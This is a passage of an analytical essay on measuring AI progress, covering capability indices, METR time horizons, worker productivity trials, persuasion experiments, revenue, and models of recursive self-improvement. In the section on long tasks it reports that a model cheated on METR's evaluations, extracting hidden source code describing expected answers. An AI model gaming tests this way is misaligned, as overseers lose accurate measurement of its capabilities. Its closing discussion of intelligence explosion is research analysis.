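The logarithmic side also has a weakness, because the size of Epoch's equal steps depends on the choice of curve. Epoch uses the logistic curve, which treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Lewis reports that in a test by Epoch, a straight line with the ends cut off fitted the benchmark data as well as the logistic curve did, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. He thinks the choice of curve affects the gaps between neighbouring models more than the overall trend.

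The slopes matter more. If every benchmark had the same slope α, one ECI point would multiply a model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor on all of them, as an Elo point does for the odds of winning. When the slopes differ, a point raises the odds more on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch assumes that benchmark curves differ only in slope and difficulty. Lewis argues that without this assumption, the data would determine only the order of the models, and the gaps between them could be almost any size.

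The index sometimes conflicts with people's impressions. An early version put the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about twice the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many users had been less impressed by it. Lewis quotes Epoch's explanation that either users saw the gain in small portions, because many notable models had come out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or the data on early models were too sparse. Lewis replies that nobody should have expected the gaps to match people's impressions. Measured in minutes, the second jump was about 30 times the first, and many users would have called it smaller than the first.

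According to Lewis, Epoch AI concedes that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points, but holds that the index is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models are. Epoch has also called its work an early attempt at stitching benchmarks together. Another reader commented on Lewis's essay that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees with him.

### Did progress speed up?

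The line on Epoch's chart is also not quite straight. Epoch estimated that the best score rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and METR's horizon began to double faster at about the same time. In the table, the horizon doubled about every five months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and about every four months between GPT-5 and Astra. The fact that two separate measures sped up together looks like strong evidence of a real acceleration. Reasoning models are a plausible cause, since OpenAI announced its first one in September 2024.

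Lewis suspects that changes in the tests produced some or all of the upward bend. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, where reasoning models do best. These benchmarks also separate models more sharply; he found that their average slope was about 1.5 times that of older ones. Such changes can bend a line upwards if the formula does not fully correct for them.

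METR's task set also combines two kinds of task. The shortest quarter are single actions, such as answering a question about a programming language, while most of the others are whole projects. Progress appears to speed up just as models finish the short tasks and start on the longer ones. Lewis shows that a single curve fits both kinds badly. When he edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every short task it had failed, its estimated horizon fell by about 25%, because the perfect results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper and it fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

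This shows that the estimates are fragile, but the acceleration could still be real. A real acceleration would also coincide with new tests, because benchmark designers write harder tests when models improve quickly. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive.

Newer data suggest another acceleration. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* for 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), above the pre-Astra trend for reasoning models. That is 24 points more than GPT-5 scored 15 months earlier, a gain of about 19 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.

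METR has also studied progress inside Anthropic, including models it had not released. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz allows that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in speed. If the acceleration is real, capability no longer rises in a straight line even in ECI points, the unit in which progress had looked linear.

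### Why small gains can lengthen tasks so much

A long task gives a model many chances to fail, like a ten-digit answer in which every digit has to be right. If a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, its chance of success is p^n. This equals one half when

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Chance of getting each step right | Number of steps the model completes half the time |
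|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest task it can manage ten times as long, even though the benchmark score rises by less than one percentage point and progress seems to have ended. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of that task. If a model's error rate halves every four months, its accuracy will therefore flatten while its time horizon grows exponentially.

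Sinha and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and tested it with a simple task. At each turn, they told language models exactly which numbers to look up and add to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so failures had to come from carrying out the steps. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

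In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord applied the same idea to METR's data. He proposed that a model has a constant risk of failing for each minute a task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has a constant risk of decaying. A model with a horizon of one hour would then succeed on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 19 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 52 seconds.

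Both formulas assume that failures are independent and that every step is equally risky. METR's results for GPT-5 are evidence against these assumptions. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of the tasks and failed in all six on another third. If its chance of success were about 50% on each attempt, only a few per cent of tasks would have produced six successes or six failures. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a great deal in how hard they are for a model.

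OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks follow the same pattern. In March 2026 its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, iXBT reports. If the risk of failure were constant over time, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so the agents should have completed about 5% of tasks that take four to eight hours. They completed 13%. By the autumn they completed 46% of the shorter tasks, which predicts about 21% for the longer ones, but they completed 35%. Success also depends on the type of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running them.

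Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. When Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier turns, the model made more errors in later turns. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. Correcting mistakes lets a model complete longer tasks. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and the task length it can manage rises from 69 steps to 693.

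So the numbers in the table are not reliable forecasts, but a small gain in reliability can still greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. That gain may come from better checking instead of better first attempts, and it probably doesn't come mainly from lower prediction error. By the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, halving the reducible part of a language model's loss takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If mistakes per step fell no faster than the reducible loss, each doubling of the horizon would also take about 90 times as much. Training compute hasn't grown 90-fold every few months, so other improvements, such as reinforcement learning and better tools, must account for much of the growth.

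### Tasks too long for the test

METR's estimates get less certain as models approach the longest tasks it has. Timothy Lee reports that in early 2026 the range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14 hours to 8 or 20. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Harder tasks are expensive to add because METR pays people at least $50 an hour to be timed on them. Timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to do it.

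Cheating by models also complicates measurement. METR (2026) began to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in the usual way and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. The model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested on the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five selected tasks.

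The November update added much longer tasks, for which METR partly had to estimate how long a person would take. It also included work that calls for judgement and has no checkable answer. Faisal reports that no model met METR's standard for this work.

METR has always said that its tasks are tidier than real work. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks this makes the chart badly misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in practice are much shorter than the chart shows, and that the gap is widening.

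As a rough check, fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's success rates gives a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2026 and a little over two hours in the autumn, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. That is a doubling about every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. At 80% reliability, the same calculation gives about 13 minutes in March and 16 in the autumn, which is hardly any progress and agrees with Naam. The 80% result is especially shaky because it extends a curve fitted to tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of about 15 minutes.

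Both results may also understate the improvement. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, and people tend to hand over harder work once the easy work succeeds. Naam's claim about the level of capability is well supported, since a one-week horizon on METR's tasks clearly does not mean that an agent can do a week of ordinary research. The evidence that capability grows more slowly at work than on METR's tests is weaker.

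### Progress over time, not per unit of computing power

Both charts plot capability against a model's release date rather than computing power, so they can't show how much capability an extra unit of computing power adds. Replacing the dates with training compute would be a start, but developers haven't published that figure for most leading models of 2026. According to a reply to Epoch's announcement of the index, gaps in a comparison with training compute are probably due to the shortage of such data for closed models, especially recent ones.

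The nearest substitute is Epoch's estimate that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months. In nine months, the horizon doubles about two and a half times and the ECI gains 10 to 11 points. Capability measured in hours has therefore grown much faster than computing power, while capability measured in ECI points has risen by a fixed amount with each doubling of computing power, as Claasen's law would predict.

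Neither figure isolates the effect of computing power, because better methods also contributed, as they did in the chess record. The added capacity also isn't all used for training, since some of it serves customers. To separate the causes, a developer would need to run an experiment like those with Hex and Connect Four, training the same kind of model with different amounts of computing power and measuring each model's time horizon.

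## Effects on people's work and on revenue

Benchmarks and time horizons measure what AI can do in a test, not what people gain from using it. Some researchers have plotted hours saved, quality of work or changes of opinion against the size of the model people used. In several of these experiments, each tenfold increase in training compute adds roughly the same modest benefit, much as Claasen's law would predict. Revenue from AI has grown far faster, but it also depends on many things other than capability.

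### Translators with thirteen models

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators to translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Most of them translated one text without help and then five more with one of 13 language models, while a small control group worked without AI. Training the largest model took just over a hundred times as much compute as training the smallest. Experienced translators graded the translations out of seven, and participants earned a bonus for each text that scored six or more.

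With AI, translators' average time per text fell from 601 seconds to 414. Among those who used AI, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by 12.3%, raised the grade by 0.25 points and raised earnings per minute by 16.1%. Slower translators, who had taken longer than the median on the unaided text, saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase. The others saved only 4.9%, which could easily be due to chance.

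The 12.3% figure is a saving of 51 seconds as a share of the average time. It comes from a straight-line fit, in which each tenfold increase in compute saves the same number of seconds. Merali also fitted a curve in which each tenfold increase saves the same percentage, about 9%. The two fits are hard to tell apart over a hundredfold range, but halving the average time would take about 12,000 times as much compute on the straight line and about 27 million times as much on the curve. The straight line must also bend eventually, because it would otherwise bring translators' time to zero after about eight tenfold increases.

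### Consultants, analysts and managers

Another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a trial with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did tasks typical of their professions, such as correcting a report on investing in Greece, and took about 26 minutes on each. Participants worked alone or with one of 13 models, and their pay rose from $15 to $30 if the result scored at least five out of seven.

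People finished about 8% faster for each year later that their model was released. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 6% reduction in time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% less time to 6% more. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly progress to compute and 44% to better algorithms. The data can't support such a precise split, since the interval is wide enough that compute could have contributed nothing or everything. The two estimates also cover different groups, because the yearly trend includes people without AI, treating them as if they had used a model from November 2022, while the compute estimate leaves them out.

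According to the paper, access to any model raised earnings per minute by 81%, but the average time per task fell by only 143 seconds out of about 1,600, which is not statistically significant. The two results can differ this much because a few very fast workers greatly raise average earnings per minute. Suppose two people each take 30 minutes to do a $15 task, earning $0.50 a minute. With AI, one takes 10 minutes and the other takes 50. Their average time is still 30 minutes, but their average earnings per minute rise by 80%, to $0.90.

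The percentage gain also depends on the baseline. It is 81% over a statistically adjusted baseline of $0.69 a minute and 50% over the control group's plain average of $0.98.

These choices also affect Merali's forecast that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% in ten years. The forecast multiplies three numbers: the share of tasks that AI can help with (19.9%), the average gain on those tasks over the decade (175%) and labour's share of costs (57%). The 175% combines the 81% with five more years of time savings at 8% a year. If the calculation starts from the fall in average time instead, the forecast productivity gain is about 8%.

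Graders' scores for the quality of the models' own answers to analytical and writing tasks rose by about half a point with each tenfold increase in compute. The weakest models scored around 3.5 and the strongest between 5 and 6. People working alone averaged 3.5, and people with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, which means that people improved the weak models' answers but made the strong models' answers worse. A participant with one of the strongest models would probably have earned more by submitting its answer unchanged.

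The assisted scores are noisy, however. They rule out a gain as large as the half point the models achieved alone, but not the quarter point per tenfold increase found among translators, who were also graded out of seven. The participants also had only a text chatbot with no tools. If a company lets an AI agent do the whole task, the user can't make the answer worse, and the value of the work may follow the model's own score more closely.

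### Changing people's minds

Experiments on persuasion have had far more participants, so their slope estimates are more precise. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, surveyed 25,982 Americans on political issues. Some first read a short message written by a person or by one of 24 language models. A message from an average-sized model moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. A message from a model with ten times as many parameters moved it 2.9 points more, or about 0.9 points per doubling. More flexible curves fitted the data no better than a logarithmic one.

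Larger models seem to have done better mainly because they wrote coherent messages that stayed on topic and argued for the assigned position, which small models often failed to do. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for this, size no longer made a significant difference. The best models already wrote coherent, relevant messages every time, so the researchers expected further growth in size to add little.

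Models had more room to improve at persuasion in conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 models whose training compute differed by a factor of more than 10,000. Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.6 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, it added a similar 1.8 points. This is good evidence that scale itself makes models more persuasive, and that the gain is logarithmic over this range.

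But how developers trained a model for conversation could matter more than its size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, presumably built with the same amount of compute, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain that large would require about 160 times as much compute. Among models that companies had trained for conversation in their own ways, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable relationship between compute and persuasiveness.

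They also got an 8-billion-parameter model to be about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The small model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to persuade. This approach uses more inference compute to make up for less training compute.

Even if persuasiveness rises in equal steps, the steps may not be equally valuable, because persuaders compete. A campaign that raises its vote share from 49% to 51% wins the office, while one that goes from 30% to 32% may gain nothing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI already moves opinion by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters do, and is more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

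Speed explains much of this advantage. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Faster computation was useful in itself here because it let the AI put more facts into the same conversation.

### From written code to software that people use

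In software, researchers can follow a gain from the first task to the finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows how much each kind of output grew among developers who had adopted all three.

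| What the developers produced | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits led to only a 30% rise in releases. Even the rise in releases may overstate the benefit to users. More new apps have appeared in the large app stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. People also have limited time for apps, so better new apps could replace older ones without raising total use. The researchers found little sign of this, since a growing share of new apps attract almost no users.

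Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release the code. The economic model behind it resembles Amdahl's law, with human work in place of the steps that have to run in order. In a simplified version with equal weights for AI's output X and human effort H, final output is

output = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which Demirer and colleagues estimate from their data. An elasticity this low means that neither input can easily replace the other. If X and H both start at 1, output is 1. With H fixed, doubling X raises output by 21% and multiplying X by ten raises it by 26%, but no increase in X can raise output by more than 26%. Returns are therefore worse than logarithmic when the amount of human effort is fixed.

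This ceiling lasts only as long as the later steps depend on people. If an AI system learned to review code reliably, people would get more done with the same effort, and the same extra code could lead to many more releases. Demirer accordingly told MIT Sloan that companies should look for where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help.

The study has limits. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, perhaps just as they were starting a busy project. The researchers tried to correct for this by matching developers on their earlier activity, and checked that adopting other coding tools did not produce the same effect. They also counted every release equally, so if AI helped developers put more improvements into each release, users gained more than 30%. The app-store data also leave out private company software, which makes up a large part of the industry.

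METR has run smaller trials that measure time directly. In early 2025 it gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and decided at random which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers thought it had saved them time. One of the researchers told Fortune that even when the AI's code was useful, programmers had to spend a lot of time cleaning it up to fit the project. Others lost time writing prompts or waiting for answers.

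In February 2026, METR reported that programmers from its first trial now needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought these estimates probably understated the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI and held back the tasks where they expected it to help most.

Between the two trials, the time horizon of the best models rose from about one hour to about five. Going from a 19% loss to an 18% gain is a big improvement for a programmer, but nobody in the trials became close to five times as productive.

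### Altman's case for spending exponentially more

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his essay *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. But he added that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning that it grows faster than exponentially. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

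His argument depends on a strong form of the claim about value. In this table, intelligence rises by one step for each tenfold increase in resources. In the third column, each step triples value. In the last column, the multiplier starts at 3 and doubles with each step.

| Resources | Intelligence | Value, exponential | Value, super-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
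| 100 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 27 | 216 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 81 | 5,184 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 243 | 248,832 |

Exponential growth in value does not by itself justify increasing spending exponentially forever. In the third column, value grows as a power law in resources, with an exponent of about one half, so each additional unit of resources adds less value than the one before. Investment could still be profitable for a while if the early returns were very high, but the margin would shrink at every step. In the last column, value falls behind resources at first but overtakes them by the final row.

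Unlike most claims about intelligence, Altman's can be tested in principle without deciding whether ECI points, Elo points or hours are the right unit. He defines intelligence by the resources that go into it, so we can look directly at how value grows with resources. If his claims are right, value must eventually grow faster than any fixed power of resources.

The worker trials don't support Altman's claim. Ten times as much training compute raised translators' earnings per minute by only 16%. But the trials can't rule the claim out, because they gave everyone the same tasks. Besides saving time on existing tasks, a small improvement can make a model just reliable enough for a new use, such as running a laboratory experiment unsupervised. If most of the value of greater intelligence comes from new uses like this, trials with fixed tasks will miss it.

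### Revenue and its confounders

Revenue includes money from new uses, so it is a natural test of Altman's claim. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that AI revenue grows about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If scores rise 14 points a year, as Epoch estimates, revenue would grow almost ninefold a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year.

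If revenue measures usefulness, usefulness has grown exponentially alongside steady gains in an index of capability, far from the straight line that Claasen's law predicts. The growth is no faster than exponential, because revenue rose by the same factor of ten for every 15 points. To support Altman's claim, the factor would have to rise, for example from 10 for one set of 15 points to 20 for the next.

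Even the tenfold figure doesn't show what an increase in capability does to revenue. Both have risen together for only a few years, and so have several other things:

- **Adoption.** If a company's subscribers increase from one million to ten million, its revenue rises tenfold even if its model hasn't changed. Part of today's growth may come from people discovering what last year's models could already do.
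- **Price.** If the price of a query falls by 90% and customers make five times as many, revenue halves although they get five times as much work done.
- **Product quality.** A coding tool that can open files and run tests may sell much better than a chat window with the same model behind it. The sales then partly reflect the engineering around the model.
- **Subsidy.** A company can sell a subscription for less than it costs to provide, using investors' money to cover the loss. Some of those customers would leave if they had to pay the full cost.

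Competition between companies adds to the problem. When two models cost the same, nearly all customers may choose the slightly better one. Its developer's revenue then jumps, but mostly at the other developer's expense. Total industry revenue avoids this effect, but the four confounders above can still distort it.

A company could separate the effect of capability from most of these other factors by randomly offering new customers different models in the same product at the same price, then comparing how much they spend. AI companies may well run such tests, but they have little reason to publish the results. Without that evidence, revenue growth shows that demand for AI is rising very fast, but not how much of the increase comes from better models.

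### What a given capability costs

Gundlach and colleagues, like Epoch, estimate that the price of a given AI capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. To estimate how much of this comes from better algorithms, Gundlach's team looked at openly available models, which companies can sell only at competitive prices, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which left a fall of about threefold a year. But record scores often come from more expensive models, so the best result on a benchmark can improve faster than what a customer gets for a fixed budget.

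For some work, the price of running a model hardly matters any more. Running the models in Merali's translation trial cost less than a dollar in total for nearly 1,400 texts, while the translators' basic pay came to about $3,000. Making those models ten times cheaper would have saved less than a dollar. The main cost was the translators' time, which a better model could reduce.

Long tasks for AI agents are different because a difficult attempt can use millions of tokens. Lower prices therefore make new uses worthwhile even when the model's abilities stay the same. Suppose an agent can check a small company's accounts for $2,000, but the company would pay only $300. If the price falls tenfold to $200, the company buys the service. The company now benefits from an agent it had no use for at the old price, but a chart of the best models' capabilities wouldn't show that gain.

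The fall in prices can also make revenue understate progress. If customers bought the same amount of the same capability every year, their spending on it would fall as fast as its price. AI companies' revenue has grown because customers buy much more, or pay for newer and more capable models.

### Money as a measure of usefulness

Money has a real unit and a true zero, which Elo and the ECI lack. After adjusting for inflation, twice as many dollars buy twice as much of other things, so it makes sense to ask whether AI revenue grows linearly or exponentially. Money also combines different uses, such as translation and programming, according to what people will pay for them, so no benchmark designer has to decide how many points each is worth.

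Customers can gain more from AI than they pay for it. A programmer who pays $20 for a tool that saves $500 worth of time gains $480 that doesn't appear in the AI company's revenue, and people who use a free chatbot add little or nothing to revenue. Competition can widen this difference by pushing prices down towards cost. Wages, profits and total output would capture more of the benefit, but they respond slowly to AI and also depend on many other things. So far the effect of AI on employment is hard to detect in national figures, even though AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially.

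Measuring benefit by revenue can also mean counting a harm as a benefit. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. A political campaign might still pay more for the newer version, because the voters who are misinformed don't pay for the model.

Money is the right unit for an investor deciding whether to buy ten times as many chips, because the investor has to recover their cost. It is much less suitable for judging whether AI has become ten times as capable, because the same model may replace a $50-an-hour worker in one country and a $5-an-hour worker doing exactly the same work in another.

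## What the argument implies for self-improving AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine more intelligent than any person could design an even better machine, and that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Felten and Thorstad both used diminishing returns to argue against him. If a large increase in a machine's intelligence makes it only slightly better at designing its successor, each generation improves little on the last and no explosion follows. This conclusion depends on how fast the returns diminish, and on whether better machines can add research effort faster than research gets harder.

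### Felten's growth equation

In the Princeton CITP post with the chess graph, Felten asked what would follow if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential improvements in the designer's intelligence led to merely linear improvements in its designs. He assumed that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

dI/dt = k × log(I)

Here I is intelligence, t is time and k is a constant. After a long time T, intelligence has grown roughly in proportion to T × log(T), which Felten describes as barely more than linear.

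Suppose k is 1, the logarithm is natural and time is measured in years. A machine with an intelligence of 10 improves by 2.3 units a year, and one with an intelligence of 1,000 improves by 6.9. The second machine is a hundred times as intelligent but improves only three times as fast. Going from 10 to 100 takes about 24 years, and going from 100 to 1,000 takes another 147. If the rate were proportional to intelligence itself, the two steps would take the same time.

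Felten, who had worked in computational complexity theory, found such diminishing returns very plausible but did not claim to know that machine design works this way. He regarded it as a question for that field, which studies how much more of a goal one can achieve with more computing resources. He concluded that the burden of proof is on people who predict an explosion. This is a good answer to Good's "unquestionably", because one plausible alternative is enough to refute that word, but the equation is much less useful as a forecast.

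### The same premise in two units

The equation's forecast depends on the unit of intelligence, which Felten doesn't specify. If today's best machine has an intelligence of 1 in the chosen unit, the logarithm is zero and the machine never improves. With a unit a tenth of that size, the same machine has an intelligence of 10 and starts improving at once.

Switching between a scale like Elo and one like winning odds changes the forecast even more. Let E be intelligence on the Elo-like scale and S, the exponential of E, be intelligence on the odds-like scale. The table applies Felten's premise to each.

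| Quantity that grows in proportion to its own logarithm | Resulting growth of E | Resulting growth of S |
|---|---|---|
| E (like Elo) | Slightly faster than a straight line | Faster than exponential |
| S (like winning odds) | Slower and slower, roughly as log(T) | Slightly faster than a straight line |

In the first row, even the percentage growth rate of S keeps rising, which many people would call an explosion. In the second row, E almost stops growing. Someone who says only that improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence could mean either.

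The chess graph can't settle which is right. In chess, the input was computing power and algorithms, and the output was an Elo rating. Felten's equation feeds the output back in as the input, so using it also requires knowing how much design work a machine with a given rating can do, which the graph doesn't show.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad argues against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate for a long period, until it is orders of magnitude greater than that of people. He stresses how much growth the hypothesis requires. At 2% a year, intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

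Felten thought that almost nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. Thorstad concedes that world population may have done so for much of the twentieth century. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated that growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad cites a 2019 United Nations projection that the population will instead level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

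One of Thorstad's main reasons for doubt is that research tends to get harder. He compares it to fishing in a pond where the most easily fooled fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued to hold because companies put in far more labour and capital. Thorstad expects artificial researchers to face the same decline, because the problems get harder regardless of who works on them.

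The eighteen-fold fall in research productivity is less damaging to Good's prediction than it sounds. If the pace of improvement stayed the same while productivity fell eighteen-fold, research effort must have risen eighteen-fold, which is just over four doublings. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same period, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If better chips had themselves done the research, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, effort would have grown much faster than was needed to keep up that pace. Chips do not design and build their successors by themselves, and much of the cost is in factories. But the example shows that falling productivity stops an explosion only if it falls faster than the machines' contribution to research rises.

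Thorstad is more persuasive when he criticizes the evidence for the opposing view. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that whenever a designer's intelligence rises, its skill at building intelligent machines rises in proportion. His example was that Alan Turing differed only slightly from an average person, yet Turing invented a computer while the average person invents nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that Turing's talent for designing machines is not the same as intelligence, since some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to do what he did.

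### Measuring software by the computing power it saves

A feedback model can avoid arbitrary units of intelligence by measuring software progress by the computing operations it saves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If developers learn to train an equally good model with half as many operations, A doubles. This compute-equivalent gain is the same whatever scale is used to score the model.

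They start from a standard economic model of research:

rate of change of A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is research effort. The exponent λ is the return to effort: when λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and when λ is lower they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

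growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

If L stays fixed and β is above zero, growth slows as A rises, as Thorstad expects. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that software twice as efficient lets the developer run twice as many equally good AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, and

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, every improvement speeds up the next one. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. If they are equal, A grows exponentially at a steady rate. The table shows one case of acceleration and one of slowing. In both, the first doubling takes a year.

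| Doubling of efficiency | Time taken if λ = 1 and β = 1/2 | Time taken if λ = 1/2 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 48 months |
| Tenth | 2 weeks | 23 years |
| All ten together | 3.3 years | 75 years |

Ideas get harder to find in both columns. In the first column, the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to compensate, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after 41 months. No real system could reach infinite efficiency, so λ and β would have to change at some point, but efficiency could rise a great deal before then.

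The first column also shows that logarithmic returns to computing power do not rule out an intelligence explosion. Suppose each doubling of efficiency adds the same number of points to a capability score, as Claasen's law would suggest. Successive gains then take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months and so on, so even the logarithmic score speeds up. Whether an explosion happens depends on how much research the machine can do with each extra point.

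### Estimates of the return to research

Only the ratio of λ to β matters for telling which column is closer to the truth, so we don't need to know the two values separately. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, this ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A ratio above one means each doubling of effort goes with more than one doubling of efficiency, so progress would accelerate.

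Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared software progress with growth in research effort in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They measured progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort, and found that software probably improves faster than research effort grows. If so, AI that could fully automate its own development might produce dramatically more advanced systems within months, without any more computing power.

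The ratio is only as reliable as the efficiency estimates, which differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues collected several. The table's last column assumes that research effort triples each year, which is their rough figure based on the growth in staff and chips at AI companies.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|
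| Initial training on text, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training on text, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training on text, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The estimates fall on both sides of 1, so they can support either forecast. Measuring efficiency got harder after 2024, when the training compute of leading models became uncertain.

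The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), which also warns that most of the progress may come from better training data instead of better algorithms. According to the article, some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, which made an explosion look less likely than it should have. They also ignored that some innovations work much better in large training runs, and so take more computing power to use, which made an explosion look more likely.

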